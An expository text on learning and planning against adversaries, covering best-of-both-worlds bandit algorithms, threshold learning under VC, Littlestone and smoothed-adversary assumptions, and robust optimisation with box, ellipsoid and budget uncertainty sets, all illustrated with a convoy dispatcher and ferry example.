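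Corruption can increase regret more when arms share information. In a *linear bandit*, each action is a list of features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so a convoy on one road also provides evidence about others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm for finitely many actions whose regret on a fixed distribution is $c^* \ln T$, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of actions. Here $c^*$ measures the smallest regret needed to collect enough evidence to rule out every inferior action. It can be far below $1/\Delta$ if some low-regret action is very informative. The algorithm also has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an adversary, without testing whether it faces one.

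Zhao and Tan prove that corruption can add more than $\sqrt{c^* C}$ to the regret. In the problems they construct, $c^*$ stays bounded as the smallest gap $\Delta$ shrinks, but a saboteur can force regret of order $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$ until this reaches $\sqrt{T}$. An informative road lets the dispatcher learn a small gap with little regret, but the saboteur also needs little corruption to hide a small gap.

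### Small losses and protected baselines

A bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is pessimistic if the best arm rarely causes a loss. Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret*, replaces T with L*, the best arm's expected total loss, and obtains a bound of order $\sqrt{KL^*} + K$. If the best of ten roads loses 1% of its convoys over a million days, this bound is about 326 with constants set to 1, compared with 3,162 for $\sqrt{KT}$. The same algorithm has logarithmic regret on a fixed distribution with a unique best arm. The regret bound for an earlier algorithm by Pogodin and Lattimore had an extra factor of ln T, which would raise the 326 to about 4,400 and cancel the benefit.

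Zhang starts with Tsallis-INF but makes the learning rate fall with the learner's past losses instead of with time, so it stays high while those losses are small. This makes rare arms a problem in the proof, because an arm with probability $p$ adds at most $p$ to the expected loss in a round but can add $\sqrt{p}$ to the error term, which is 100 times as much when $p = 0.0001$. Zhang therefore subtracts from each arm's probability an amount proportional to the square root of that probability, which reduces the rarest arms to zero, and rescales the rest. The loss estimates also use Neu's implicit exploration.

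A dispatcher may already have a schedule that works, and an employer who will tolerate experiments only if she does almost as well as the schedule would have. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ against every fixed route allows her to fall behind the schedule by the same order. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents DUET, an algorithm whose expected loss exceeds that of such a *baseline* by only order $\ln T$. DUET also has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors against an adversary, and polylogarithmic regret on a fixed distribution with a unique best action.

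DUET follows a learning algorithm with probability α, which starts small, and the baseline otherwise. It runs two tests on its estimated losses. If the learner's regret exceeds a budget R, DUET doubles R and restarts with a small α. If the learner's regret is at most R but the baseline trails the best fixed action by more than 4R, DUET doubles α. In that case, the learner has beaten the baseline by at least 3R on these estimates. Because DUET followed the learner with probability α, its expected gain is about 3αR, which covers a possible loss of about 2αR after the doubling.

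In Hu and colleagues' setting, an action can combine several arms, as a route combines stretches of road, and the protection requires the baseline to use every arm with positive probability. Otherwise, keeping regret against the baseline to order ln T can force regret of order T/ln T against the best action. The guarantee also limits only the expected loss, so a single run can fall further behind. Some extra regret against the best action is unavoidable. Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues proved in 2008 that, even with full information and two actions, an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best action must in some cases fall behind a uniform mixture of actions by order $\sqrt{T}$.

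### What no algorithm can combine

Both of Tsallis-INF's guarantees concern pseudo-regret. Zimmert and Seldin report that Auer and Chiang proved limits on stronger guarantees. An algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on fixed distributions can't also have either optimal adversarial regret with high probability or optimal expected regret against an adaptive adversary.

A rough argument explains the first limit. A learner with logarithmic regret observes only about ln T losses from an arm that looks inferior. If that arm is actually the best by a wide margin, the probability that these observations all mislead the learner falls only as a power of T, and when they do, the regret is of order T. An optimal high-probability bound would allow regret of order T only with a probability that falls exponentially in T. The learner can reduce the risk by testing the arm more often, but then it gives up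 the optimal rate on fixed distributions. SAO makes this trade, and the high-probability versions of its two bounds both contain extra logarithmic factors.

Expected regret hides such runs because lucky runs with negative regret can offset them, as in the two-road example for Exp3. An adaptive adversary sees the learner's choices, so it can often tell whether a run is lucky or unlucky. It can then prolong the unlucky runs and keep the lucky ones from reaching negative regret.

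Similar limits apply when the learner only has to name the best arm at the end and losses along the way don't count, which is the task *Best of both worlds* studies. It appears to be the 2018 conference paper of that title by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Peter Bartlett and colleagues, reissued in 2026 with computer-checked proofs in Lean 4. Zimmert and Seldin cite its main negative result with the 2018 date.

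Against an adversary, playing every arm equally often at random is already close to optimal for this task. On a fixed distribution, a learner can do better by dropping bad arms early. In each case the probability of naming the wrong arm after n rounds is roughly $e^{-n/H}$, up to constants and logarithms, where H measures the difficulty of the problem. If $\Delta_{(k)}$ is the gap of the arm ranked k-th, and the best arm's gap is its lead over the second, the measures are:

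| Learner | Difficulty H | Ten arms, all gaps 0.1 | 50 arms, gaps from 0.02 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a fixed distribution | $\max_k k/\Delta_{(k)}^2$ | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Limit for a learner that is also robust | $\frac{1}{\Delta_{(1)}} \max_k k/\Delta_{(k)}$ | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Uniform random play | $K/\Delta_{(1)}^2$ | 1,000 | 125,000 |

In the last column, the gaps grow like the square root of the rank. For the running example, a robust learner needs no more rounds than a specialist at this level of precision, because all the inferior arms are equally hard to rule out. With the 50 arms, it would need about five times as many rounds for the same error. The theorem's constants are too large to prove this factor of five for only 50 arms, but the ratio grows like $\sqrt{K}$ for gaps of this shape.

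The proof uses a road that is clearly bad for an early part of the season and then slightly better than all the others. Its early losses are so heavy that another road still has a lower total loss at the end. An efficient learner soon stops using the road and sees few of those losses, so it can't reliably distinguish this season from one in which the road was the best throughout.

*Best of both worlds* also gives a simple rule that comes close to the limit in many cases. The learner ranks the arms by their estimated totals and plays the k-th arm with probability proportional to 1/k. With ten arms, the top-ranked arm gets 34% of the plays and the last gets 3.4%. Uniform play would give each arm 10%, so the rule reduces no arm's share by more than a factor of about three. The guarantee against an adversary therefore weakens by about the same factor.

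## When there are infinitely many candidate rules

Hedge's regret bound of $\sqrt{T \ln K/2}$ grows so slowly with K that it is only about 3,200 for a billion arms over a million rounds. But the bound is infinite when there are infinitely many arms. For some infinite sets of arms, learning is easy when the data are random but impossible when an adversary chooses the data.

Suppose every convoy must ford the same river. Each morning a gauge shows the depth x on a scale from 0 to 1, and trucks can cross if x is at most a fixed limit θ, which the dispatcher doesn't know. She predicts whether they can cross, and a scout then checks. Her loss is 1 if she was wrong and 0 otherwise. Each possible θ gives a *threshold rule*, and her regret is the number of mistakes she makes minus the number the best threshold in hindsight would have made. She has full information, because the scout's report shows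 which thresholds would have been right.

### Learning a threshold from independent examples

If the depths are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious rule works well. The dispatcher predicts "passable" only when the depth is no greater than the largest at which trucks have already crossed. After n days, she errs only if the new depth is passable and exceeds every passable depth so far. The largest passable depth among the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have come on any day, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/(n + 1).

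The expected number of mistakes in T days is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about ln T + 0.58, or 14.4 for a million days. Any other threshold that fits all the past reports is wrong with probability at most 2/(n + 1), because it can be wrong only if the new depth is either the largest passable one or the smallest impassable one.

### The midpoint strategy

Now suppose a saboteur upstream controls a sluice and can set the depth exactly. Each day he chooses the midpoint of the interval in which θ may still lie, and a coin toss decides whether the trucks can cross. Here are four days against the cautious rule:

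| Day | Interval still undecided | Depth | Prediction | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Impassable | Passable |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | Impassable | Impassable |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | Impassable | Impassable |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | Impassable | Passable |

The dispatcher made two mistakes, but a threshold of 0.6 fits all four reports. However long the game lasts, some interval of thresholds fits every report. Each of her predictions is wrong with probability 1/2, the same as if she had guessed, whatever rule she uses and whether or not she randomises. Over T days, she expects T/2 mistakes and the best threshold makes none, so her expected regret is T/2, or 500,000 over a million days.

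The saboteur doesn't need to control whether trucks can cross. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and he knows its value, the midpoint strategy reveals its binary digits one at a time, and those digits behave like independent coin tosses. He can fix every depth before the first day without seeing her predictions, which makes him an oblivious adversary, so keeping her random draws secret doesn't help her.

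### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of the size of a set of rules explain the difference. A set of rules *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the set produces those labels. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. Thresholds can give a single depth either label, but no threshold makes the deeper of two depths passable and the shallower one impassable. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1.

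The *Littlestone dimension* allows each input to depend on the earlier labels. It uses a *mistake tree*, in which every node is an input with two branches below it, one for each possible label. The rules shatter the tree if, for each path from top to bottom, at least one rule fits all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree the rules shatter. For thresholds, the tree starts at 0.5, branches to 0.25 and 0.75, and can continue to any depth, so the dimension is infinite. The four days in the table follow one path down this tree.

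*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes Nick Littlestone's result that, if some rule fits every label, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals the Littlestone dimension. His algorithm splits the rules that still fit into two groups by their prediction for the current input, and follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining rules have dimension L, the two groups can't both have dimension L, because joining their trees under the current input would give a tree of depth L + 1. A mistake rules out the group the algorithm followed and leaves the other, so it lowers the dimension by at least 1.

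When no rule fits every label, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, give these rates:

| | Independent inputs | Inputs chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant measure | VC dimension d | Littlestone dimension L |
| Regret, up to constants | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{LT}$ |
| Measure for thresholds | 1 | Infinite |
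| Regret for thresholds, a million rounds | About 1,000 | 500,000 |

The adversarial rate is the best possible. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) extends it from two labels to any number, even infinitely many. According to *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023), no learner can succeed against an adversary if the Littlestone dimension is infinite, even when some rule fits every label.

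### Limited precision

The midpoint strategy needs one more binary digit of precision every day. By day 20, the saboteur has to set the depth with a precision of about one part in a million. If the gauge has only n marks, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds falls to about $\log_2 n$. With 1,000 marks, a dispatcher who follows the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those thresholds. A standard 64-bit number can take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values between 0 and 1, which allows only about 62 mistakes.

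In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) place no limit on the adversary's precision but weaken the benchmark. They count a benchmark rule as wrong on an input unless it gives that input's correct label to every input within distance γ. Once the undecided interval is narrower than γ, a threshold inside it counts as wrong every day, and a threshold far outside it is wrong on about half the days, so the benchmark does no better than the dispatcher.

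For thresholds over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 2,700 with γ = 0.001 and 3,800 with γ = 0.000001, so a thousand times more precision raises it by only 40%. The bound restricts only how far the dispatcher falls behind this benchmark, so she can still make many mistakes when most depths are close to the limit.

### Smoothed adversaries

The saboteur may also face noise he can't control, such as wind that changes the depth after he sets the sluice. In 2011, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari brought this idea into online learning from *smoothed analysis*. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had developed smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on rare inputs.

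A *smoothed adversary* chooses a distribution in each round, and chance draws the input from it. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, require that for every set A of inputs

$$P_t(A) \le \frac{U(A)}{\sigma}$$

where $P_t$ is the adversary's distribution in round t, U is the uniform distribution and σ is a number between 0 and 1. Other base distributions can replace U. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from U. With σ = 0.01, the saboteur can confine the depth to an interval of length 0.01 but no shorter. He may use everything that has happened so far when he chooses the distribution, and nothing restricts the labels. A smoothed adversary is a special case of one that chooses from a given set of distributions, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out.

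This restriction defeats the midpoint strategy because the saboteur can no longer reliably place a report inside a very short interval. Suppose some threshold fits every report, and the dispatcher uses the midpoint of the undecided interval as her threshold. Each mistake at least halves the interval, so after 27 mistakes it is shorter than 10⁻⁸. With σ = 0.01, each day's report then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the interval, which adds at most one expected mistake over a million days. She therefore expects at most 28 mistakes instead of 500,000.

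For arbitrary labels and any set of rules with VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{Td \ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}} + d \ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. For thresholds with σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is about 4,300 with constants set to 1.

The proof replaces the infinite set of rules with a finite one. For example, the dispatcher can run Hedge on 100,000 thresholds spaced 0.00001 apart, with a regret bound of about 2,400. Any other threshold disagrees with the nearest one on the grid only when the depth falls between the two, in a gap shorter than 0.00001. With σ = 0.01, a depth falls in a given gap with probability at most 0.001, or about 1,000 times in a million days.

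It is harder to show that no gap receives far more depths than this, because an adaptive adversary can use the earlier depths to choose the next distribution. General sets of rules may also have infinitely many such gaps. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) had left open whether some sets with finite VC dimension are unlearnable against an adaptive adversary.

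Haghtalab and colleagues settled the question with a *coupling*, a way of generating two random processes together. If the saboteur wants a uniform draw from a set that covers 1% of the scale, he can make 2,000 uniform draws from the whole scale and pick one at random from those that land in his set. If he does this every day for a million days, the probability that all the draws miss his set on at least one day is below 0.2%. His million depths are therefore almost certainly among two billion independent uniform draws, and standard results for independent data limit how many of those draws can fall in any gap.

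Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. The saboteur can divide the scale into 1/σ equal pieces, choose a piece each day and pick a depth within it at random. If the rules change only at the boundaries between pieces, he has as much power as an unrestricted adversary with 1/σ possible inputs.

### What the learner can compute

A finite grid is practical for one threshold, but the number of rules it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. With a spacing of 0.00001 and a VC dimension of 10, the standard bound on that number is about 10⁶⁶. Researchers therefore ask what a learner can do with an *oracle*, a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any given data. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that even a learner with an oracle needs time of order $\sqrt{N}$ to compete with N rules against an unrestricted adversary.

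Smoothed adversaries make the problem easier. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a learner that achieves regret of order $\sqrt{Td\,\sigma^{-1/2}}$ with one oracle call per round. The learner adds random invented examples to the past data before each call, so that one new label can't change its choice too predictably. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, independently found efficient algorithms that also cover numerical predictions. They prove that if a learner must commit to one of the rules before seeing the input, it needs computing time of at least order $\sigma^{-1/2}$, although the number of rounds it needs grows only like $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

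These algorithms must draw samples from the base distribution. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. In each round, the learner attaches a fresh normally distributed random number to every past input, as a bonus or penalty for labelling it one way, and calls the oracle to find the best rule. It does not require σ or the horizon as input, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm without access to the base distribution can improve on this by more than a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

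For thresholds over a million rounds, ignoring constants and further logarithms, the rates give:

| σ | Known base, unlimited computing | Known base, one oracle call per round | Unknown base, one oracle call per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,100 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3,700 | 31,600 | 1 million |

The figure in the bottom right cell equals the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. A very weak smoothness assumption helps only a learner that knows the base distribution.

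### How much concentration is too much

Blanchard and colleagues determine which restrictions on the adversary's distributions make every set of rules with finite VC dimension learnable. As a region's probability under some fixed base distribution shrinks to zero, its probability under any allowed distribution must also shrink to zero, though not necessarily in proportion.

If this condition fails, the adversary can place some fixed probability ε on any one of infinitely many separate regions. He can then treat the regions as points on a line and use the midpoint strategy. The input lands in the region he wants in a fraction ε of the rounds, so he forces on the order of εT mistakes on a set of rules with VC dimension 1.

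If only N regions can each receive probability ε, a learner that knows the allowed distributions has regret of at most order $\sqrt{dT \ln(TN)} + \varepsilon T$. With d = 1, ε = 0.001, a million regions and a million rounds, the bound is about 6,300 with constants set to 1.

### Checking a bound

Before relying on a regret bound, a user should count the rules it compares the learner with. If the number is finite, Hedge's bound holds against an adversary, but it may be too large to be useful. For example, a neural network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ rules. With that many rules, Hedge's bound exceeds the number of rounds for about the first 5.5 million rounds, and it guarantees an average regret of 0.01 only after about 55 billion. If the number of rules is infinite, the user should check which dimension appears in the bound. A bound based on VC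 dimension doesn't apply to adversarial inputs without a further restriction, such as smoothness.

The user also needs to know how precisely an adversary can choose the inputs, and whether noise is added afterwards. If wind shifts the depth randomly by up to 0.01 either way, σ is about 0.02. But if each input consists of 1,000 measurements with independent noise of this size, σ is $0.02^{1000}$. For linear rules on those measurements, which have a VC dimension of 1,001, the smoothed regret bound over a million rounds is about 5.9 million with constants set to 1, so it guarantees nothing. An adversary who sends a digital file directly to the learner can choose every bit, with no noise added.

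## Robust optimisation for a plan made once

The learning algorithms so far can tolerate mistakes because they can make fewer in later rounds, but some plans are made only once. Suppose the dispatcher must send 100 crates across a river in one ferry crossing. Each crate should weigh 50 kg but may be up to 5 kg heavier or lighter, and she has to book the ferry before anyone weighs them. If the load exceeds the ferry's limit, the ferry sinks.

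In robust optimisation, the planner chooses an uncertainty set for the data and considers only plans that satisfy every constraint for all data in the set. The planner then picks the one with the best guaranteed result. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) assume that the planner makes every decision before the data are known, can't tolerate a violated constraint while the data stay within the set, and isn't responsible for what happens if they fall outside it.

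### Small errors in the data

Small errors in the data can cause large violations. Ben-Tal and colleagues show this with PILOT4, a linear programme from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. A *linear programme* minimises or maximises a weighted sum of the decisions while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

One of PILOT4's constraints requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the solution that ordinary software finds, the sum consists of one exact term of about 104,958 and seven terms that have uncertain coefficients and total about −104,935. If all seven coefficients are wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum falls by about 105, which violates the constraint by about 450% of the required minimum.

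Random errors are nearly as bad. Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of independent errors, each up to 0.1%. The solution violated the constraint in half of the samples, and in 18% of the samples the violation exceeded 150% of the right-hand side. An optimal solution often leaves no slack in a constraint, so any error in the wrong direction violates it.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the data could make the original optimal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%.

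### Box, ellipsoid and budget

The constraint is $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, where the $x_j$ are the decisions and the $a_j$ are the expected coefficients. The true coefficients are $a_j + \eta_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the largest possible error and $\eta_j$ lies between −1 and 1. The error in coefficient $j$ can raise the left side by at most $w_j = d_j \lvert x_j \rvert$, called the coefficient's *influence*. Each crate's influence is 5 kg.

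A robust plan satisfies the constraint with a margin to spare:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \text{margin} \le b$$

The margin depends on the uncertainty set. In the table, n is the number of uncertain coefficients, and Ω and Γ are numbers the planner chooses.

| Uncertainty set | Errors it covers | Margin | Margin for the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $-1 \le \eta_j \le 1$ for every j | $\sum_j w_j$ | 500 kg |
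| Ellipsoid | $\sum_j \eta_j^2 \le \Omega^2$ | $\Omega \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$ | 50Ω kg |
| Budget | $-1 \le \eta_j \le 1$ for every j, and $\sum_j \lvert\eta_j\rvert \le \Gamma$ | Sum of the Γ largest $w_j$ | 5Γ kg |

The box, which A. L. Soyster introduced in 1973, allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once. The ellipsoid, from work in the late 1990s by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and colleagues, excludes most such combinations. When few coefficients are uncertain, the ellipsoid alone can require a larger margin than the box. With only one, the margin is Ω times that coefficient's influence. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's version therefore also keeps each error between −1 and 1.

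Bertsimas and Sim (2001) proposed the budget in *The Price of Robustness*. A budget of Γ lets any Γ coefficients take their worst values while the others keep their expected ones. If Γ isn't a whole number, one more coefficient moves part of the way to its worst value. A budget of 0 gives no protection, and a budget of n gives the box.

### Why the budget version stays linear

With Γ = 30, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 of the 100 coefficients, and the constraint has to hold for all of them. Bertsimas and Sim avoid listing them by using *linear duality*, which replaces a maximum by a minimum with the same value. The margin is itself the solution of a small linear programme, in which an opponent decides how far to push each coefficient:

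$$\max_u \sum_j w_j u_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j u_j \le \Gamma, \quad 0 \le u_j \le 1$$

Take any numbers λ ≥ 0 and $s_j \ge 0$ for which $\lambda + s_j \ge w_j$ for every j. Whatever the opponent does,

$$\sum_j w_j u_j \le \sum_j (\lambda + s_j)\,u_j \le \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j s_j$$

The right side is therefore never smaller than the margin. For a whole number Γ, it equals the margin if λ is the Γ-th largest influence and each $s_j$ is the amount by which $w_j$ exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. For example, with influences of 5, 3 and 2 and a budget of 2, the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Setting λ = 3 and the $s_j$ to 2, 0 and 0 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

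So a plan satisfies the robust constraint exactly when some nonnegative λ, $s_j$ and $y_j$ satisfy

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j s_j \le b, \qquad \lambda + s_j \ge d_j y_j, \qquad -y_j \le x_j \le y_j$$

Here $y_j$ stands in for the absolute value of $x_j$. Since Γ and the $d_j$ are fixed, every expression is linear in the unknowns, so a solver can choose λ, $s_j$ and $y_j$ along with the plan. The method also works when some decisions must be whole numbers, a case in which the ellipsoid's square root is harder to handle.

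The solution also indicates how much the best objective value would fall with more protection. According to Bertsimas and Sim, a small increase in Γ normally lowers it at a rate of λ times the constraint's shadow price, which is the gain from relaxing the constraint's limit b by one unit.

### Choosing the budget

If at most Γ coefficients differ from their expected values, the constraint holds for certain. It usually holds in other cases too, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the ferry, the load exceeds the margin only if the $\eta_j$ add up to more than Γ. For independent errors that are symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

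$$P(\text{violation}) \le e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

Bertsimas and Sim prove that the same bound holds when the influences differ. With 100 coefficients, the bound is 1% when Γ is $\sqrt{200 \ln 100}$, or about 30.3. The margin is then 152 kg, 30% of the box's 500 kg, so the dispatcher can book a ferry with a limit of 5,152 kg instead of 5,500 kg.

The ellipsoid's bound is $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$, so a 1% guarantee requires Ω of about 3.03 and the same 152 kg margin as the budget. The two margins differ when the influences are very unequal. If 30 crates can be wrong by 5 kg and the other 70 by only a few grams, the ellipsoid requires about 83 kg, while the budget of 30.3 still requires about 150 kg. The dispatcher can close this gap by protecting the 70 fully, which adds almost nothing to the margin, and setting Γ for the other 30 alone.

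Bertsimas and Sim also derive a tighter bound, which errors of plus or minus the maximum with equal probability can attain. For a violation probability of 1%, the two bounds require these budgets:

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ | Γ from the tighter bound | Margin as a share of the box's, equal influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
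| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The last column uses the tighter bound. With five coefficients the budget saves nothing, because all five errors can easily point the same way.

### What protection cost in three problems

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on the problem of choosing cargo from 200 items, with a total weight limit of 4,000 and possible errors of 10% in each item's weight. Without protection, the best cargo is worth 5,592. Full protection reduces this value by 5.5%, but a budget that keeps the probability of overloading below 0.6% reduces it by only 1.5%. A budget that keeps the probability below one in 50,000 reduces the value by 2.4%.

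The budget helped much less on PILOT4, with allowed errors of 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%. Accepting a violation probability of about 0.1% reduced that loss only to 7.05%, and accepting one of 50% reduced it to 3.7%. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so fewer errors can cancel out.

The third problem divides money among 150 stocks, with higher expected returns on the riskier ones. Bertsimas and Sim simulated 10,000 outcomes in which each stock independently had either its best or its worst return. The figures are for each unit of money invested:

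| Budget Γ | Expected value | Lowest simulated value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 0.289 |
| 15 | 1.172 | 1.121 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 0.024 |

With no protection, the plan puts all the money into the stock with the highest expected return. A moderate protection budget spreads the money widely. Above a budget of about 41, the plan suddenly puts everything into one stock again, the one with the best worst case. If every stock can have its worst return at once, spreading the money no longer limits the loss. Raising the budget from 40 to 45 lowers the expected value by 0.018 and almost doubles the standard deviation, but raises the lowest simulated value by only 0.002. Full protection makes sense here only if something could push all the returns down together.

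### Errors that move together

The small margin of 152 kg relies on errors cancelling. A supplier who wants to sink the ferry can add 1.6 kg to every crate, less than a third of the error she allowed for, and the total of 160 kg exceeds the margin. Even without a saboteur, scales that read 2 kg too low would let 200 kg of extra cargo on board.

Inspecting individual crates may not reveal the problem. Suppose a single cause makes every crate 5 kg too heavy or every crate 5 kg too light, with equal probability. Each crate's error is symmetric, as the bound requires, but the load exceeds the margin half the time instead of at most 1% of the time.

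*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) shows that the bound doesn't need symmetric errors, as long as each error averages zero. Without independence, the paper's bound weakens to $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n^2)}$. For 100 coefficients and a budget of 30.3, this is about 95.5%, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing it to 1% would take a budget of over 300, although a budget of 100 already gives the box, which contains every possible error.

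If the planner knows the common causes, she can include them in the model. Bertsimas and Sim describe a version in which a few independent factors drive all the errors and the budget applies to the factors. With only five factors, a 1% guarantee requires protection against all five at their worst.

Against an adversary, the planner should base Γ on the number of values the adversary can change rather than on a violation probability. Suppose guards ensure that a saboteur can tamper with at most 30 crates, by up to 5 kg each, and the others weigh exactly 50 kg. Then Γ = 30 protects the ferry with certainty. If the saboteur can reach all 100 crates, the planner needs the box uncertainty set.

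### Defending two sites

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, study how to divide a limited resource among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the greatest effect, whereas an adversary calls for spreading it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Suppose a strike would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 60 at site B, and the defender has 62 units of protection. Each unit reduces the loss by 1 at A or by 1.2 at B. If the strike is random, it hits A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7.

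Against chance, one unit reduces the expected loss by 0.3 at A and by 0.84 at B. The defender should therefore give B the 50 units that eliminate its loss and put the remaining 12 at A. An adversary would then strike A and cause a loss of 88. To minimise the worst loss, she makes the two sites equally attractive. With a units at A, this means

$$100 - a = 60 - 1.2\,(62 - a)$$

which gives 52 units at A and 10 at B.

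| Plan | Units at A and B | Loss if A or B is hit | Expected loss against chance | Loss against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For chance | 12 and 50 | 88 or 0 | 26.4 | 88 |
| In proportion to possible losses | 38.75 and 23.25 | 61.25 or 32.1 | 40.8 | 61.25 |
| Robust | 52 and 10 | 48 or 48 | 48 | 48 |

Golany and colleagues point out that the common practice of dividing resources proportionally matches neither optimal policy. In this example, proportional division comes second in both columns.

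The price of robustness is 48 − 26.4 = 21.6, which the defender pays if only chance is at work. Against an adversary, the robust plan saves 88 − 48 = 40. If the probability of an adversary is p, the robust plan is better on average when

$$40p > 21.6\,(1 - p)$$

or when p is above about 0.35.

Each unit that the defender moves from B to A adds 0.54 to the expected loss against chance and removes 1 from the loss against an adversary. These amounts are the same for all 40 units that separate the plans, so a compromise can't beat both plans, and she should move either all of the units or none. Choosing a plan at random and keeping it secret doesn't help either. Losses at each site fall in proportion to protection until they reach zero, so a random choice gives expected losses no lower than those of the average plan.

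### A threshold from real cities

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, prove that a break-even probability also exists in a more general model. They calculate it for 47 American urban areas and a defence budget of $675 million, assuming that each extra dollar spent on a city reduces the probability of a successful attack by less than the one before.

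In one case, a non-strategic attacker chooses between New York and Chicago at random. A defender who plans for this attacker spends the whole budget on those two cities and expects to lose $7.5 million. Under that plan, a strategic attacker would hit undefended San Francisco and cause a $57 million loss. A defender who plans for the strategic attacker spreads the budget over six cities and expects to lose $20.9 million against either attacker. The second plan loses $13.4 million more than the first if the attacker is non-strategic and $36.1 million less if he is strategic, so its expected loss is lower when a strategic attacker is more than 27% likely.

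Because extra spending has diminishing returns, a compromise can do better than either plan, but the gain is small. If the two types are equally likely, the best compromise has an expected loss of $20.5 million, compared with $20.9 million for the plan designed for a strategic attacker.

The 27% threshold is the highest that Shan and Zhuang find with this budget in these cases. It stays below 42% with budgets of up to $2 billion, though they acknowledge that it can exceed 50% in extreme cases. A defender with no idea which attacker she faces should therefore usually plan for the strategic one.

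These calculations treat the probability of an adversary as fixed. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* also lets the attacker choose how much effort to make, and finds that stronger defences can either increase or decrease that effort. A defender may then have to estimate the probability and severity of attack separately for each plan.

### Are robust plans too conservative?

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that their robust solutions to the NETLIB problems lose almost nothing in optimality. With data errors of 0.1%, the objective value was less than 1% worse in every problem. For small errors, these results are good evidence against the usual objection to robust plans, which is that the worst case hardly ever happens, so preparing for it wastes money. Bertsimas and Sim make this criticism of the box uncertainty set.

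Protection can worsen the result much more when the uncertainty set is larger. It worsened the result by 7.1% for PILOT4 with errors of 2%. In the two-site example, the robust plan's expected loss against chance is 82% higher than that of the plan designed for chance. A planner should therefore measure the effect for her own problem by solving it with and without protection.

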